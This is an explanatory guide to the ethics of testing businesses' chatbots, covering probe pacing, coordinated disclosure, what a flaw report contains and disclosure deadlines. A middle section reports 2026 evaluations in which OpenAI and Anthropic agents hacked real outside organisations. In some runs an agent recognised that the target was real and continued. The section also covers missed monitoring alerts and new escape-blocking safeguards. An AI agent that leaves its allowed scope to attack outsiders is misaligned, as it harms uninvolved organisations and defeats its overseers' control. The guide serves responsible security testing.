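The custom of sending probes slowly needs the most adjustment for chatbots. A probe costs its recipient almost nothing, so spreading probes out removes most of the burden. But 3,000 chatbot messages cost the recipient $30 whether the tester sends them in a day or a month. Going slowly still protects the website from overload and gives the tester time to notice problems.

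Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* that even harmless scans create noise for administrators watching for attacks. An administrator who wanted to avoid all 36 of Ullrich's groups might have to contact each one. If many groups began testing chatbots, a shared opt-out list would spare shop owners from contacting each group separately.

### Tests that reached outsiders in 2026

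In 2026, AI agents broke into several real organisations during tests unrelated to those organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring how well their own models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The tests should have stayed inside closed environments.

| Tests | Outsiders affected | When they found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hugging Face, and four accounts on four other services | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI told it of the connection on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
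| Anthropic, three incidents from April 2026 onwards | Three organisations, one of which had several hundred rows of data exposed; harmful code also ran on 15 outside systems | Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, when it had still not reached one of them |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident in January 2026 | Anthropic doesn't name them | Anthropic found the incident in August and had notified everyone affected by 9 September |

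OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was notifying the owners of the other services directly. It had also told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had exploited. On 17 July, before it knew that its own agents were responsible, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity during one of the tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Under its new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also specifying who decides on matters such as notifying affected outsiders.

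Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a quicker response once the company started looking. It stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations three days later. But the earliest incident dated from April, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they had spent up to three months without knowing that they might need to change their passwords.

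The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missed transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, before the outside review began. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

These cases are a warning against relying on a model to stop itself. In four runs that affected the same organisation, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. A newer model stopped in a different incident, but Anthropic cautions that a handful of cases isn't a controlled comparison. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had made clear which systems were out of scope. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further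 safeguard, a program that watches for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the OpenAI case for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Mother Jones reports that, because they had so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower first inquiries to establish the basic facts.

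Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that by October METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents. Evaluators can cause the same kind of accident in their own tests. METR (2026) searched its evaluations and said in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

The incidents raise more concern about an agent that a tester uses to question the shop's bot than about the bot itself. The tester should block the agent's access to everything except the chat window, because an instruction to stay there may not be enough. The incidents don't show that the model behind the bot would attack anyone, and OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual setup.

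### Whom to tell

In coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing it. If a tester finds a message that makes a shop's bot reveal a stranger's order, the shop can switch off the order-lookup tool within minutes, but it probably can't repair the plugin. The plugin's vendor can fix the flaw once it has the exact message. The model's developer may be able to make the model resist such messages, which would also help other products that use it.

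The tester often won't know which company is at fault, so it makes sense to tell the shop and the vendor on the same day. The shop needs to know what the bot is revealing and how to stop it. It doesn't need the exact message that triggers the flaw, and sending that message to fewer people reduces the chance that it leaks. The tester should also tell the model's developer if the message works on another product that uses the same model.

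If the flaw affects 5,000 websites, writing to every owner may be impractical. *The Menlo Report* suggests notifying a service provider that can reach the people affected, and having a plan in case it can't or won't act. Kaya and colleagues had mixed results when they reported flaws to plugin vendors, so a tester should have another route ready, such as the national cybersecurity agency. *The Menlo Report* also recommends preparing a list of contacts before the research begins, which saves time if the test causes damage.

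### What a flaw report contains

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI lags far behind software security in handling reports from outsiders. They propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws, so that companies can reproduce them and decide which to deal with first. A report on the shop's bot could contain:

- the website, the plugin version, the model if known, and the date and time of the test;
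- the exact messages, and how many attempts succeeded;
- what went wrong, whom it could harm, and which law or company policy it seems to break;
- whether the tester saw personal data, and what happened to it;
- who else has received the report, and when the tester plans to publish.

The vendor can use the success rate to decide how many times to try the message. If the message worked in 7 of 20 attempts, a vendor that tries it once has about a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might close the report. Ten attempts would reduce that chance to about 1%.

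The 2025 paper also calls for companies to accept reports about a much wider range of problems than security flaws, and to give researchers legal protection. Without a programme for these reports, a tester who finds that a bot serves speakers of one dialect badly may be able to tell only customer service.

Some flaws affect several developers. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who reports it only to the first company leaves the rest exposed. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues therefore want shared infrastructure that would pass a report to everyone affected. At present, the researcher has to find each company's contact address and read its rules.

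Timing is also harder when several developers' systems share a flaw. If one developer fixes a jailbreak and announces it, attackers can try it on the other systems. A common publication date avoids this, but a slow company could keep asking for extensions, so the researcher should set a limit at the start.

### How long to wait, and what to publish

Disclosure deadlines in software security offer some starting points for reporting flaws in AI systems. Google's Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University gives them 45. AI researchers have followed similar schedules. In 2023, a team that got ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data, including personal details, waited 90 days after telling OpenAI before publishing.

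The right delay before disclosure depends on who is harmed in the meantime and how long the repair takes. A wrong returns deadline costs customers money every week and takes minutes to correct, so two weeks is generous. A plugin flaw may justify 90 days, because the vendor has to write and test a repair and the shops then have to install it. Flaws in a model may take longer still. The developer might block the known wording of an attack within a day, but retraining the model to resist all attacks of that kind could take months. If criminals are already using a flaw, the tester should warn people much sooner.

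*The Menlo Report* points out that attackers may use a published flaw faster than others can repair it. But if the flaw stays secret, shop owners can't protect themselves. If nobody answers, the tester should try a phone call or another contact, then publish a limited warning when the deadline passes. The warning could name the plugin and the affected versions and tell owners to switch off order lookup, without giving the message that triggers the leak. Anthropic similarly promised one lightly redacted transcript of its incidents and held back the others to protect the organisations involved.

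In most cases the tester shouldn't name the shop, because its owner didn't write the faulty plugin and naming her would give attackers a target. But if she knows that her bot is giving customers the wrong deadline and won't correct it, naming her shop is fair, provided the tester has shown her the findings and publishes her reply. For the plugin flaw, the tester can release the exact message once most websites have installed the fix, so that other researchers can check the result.
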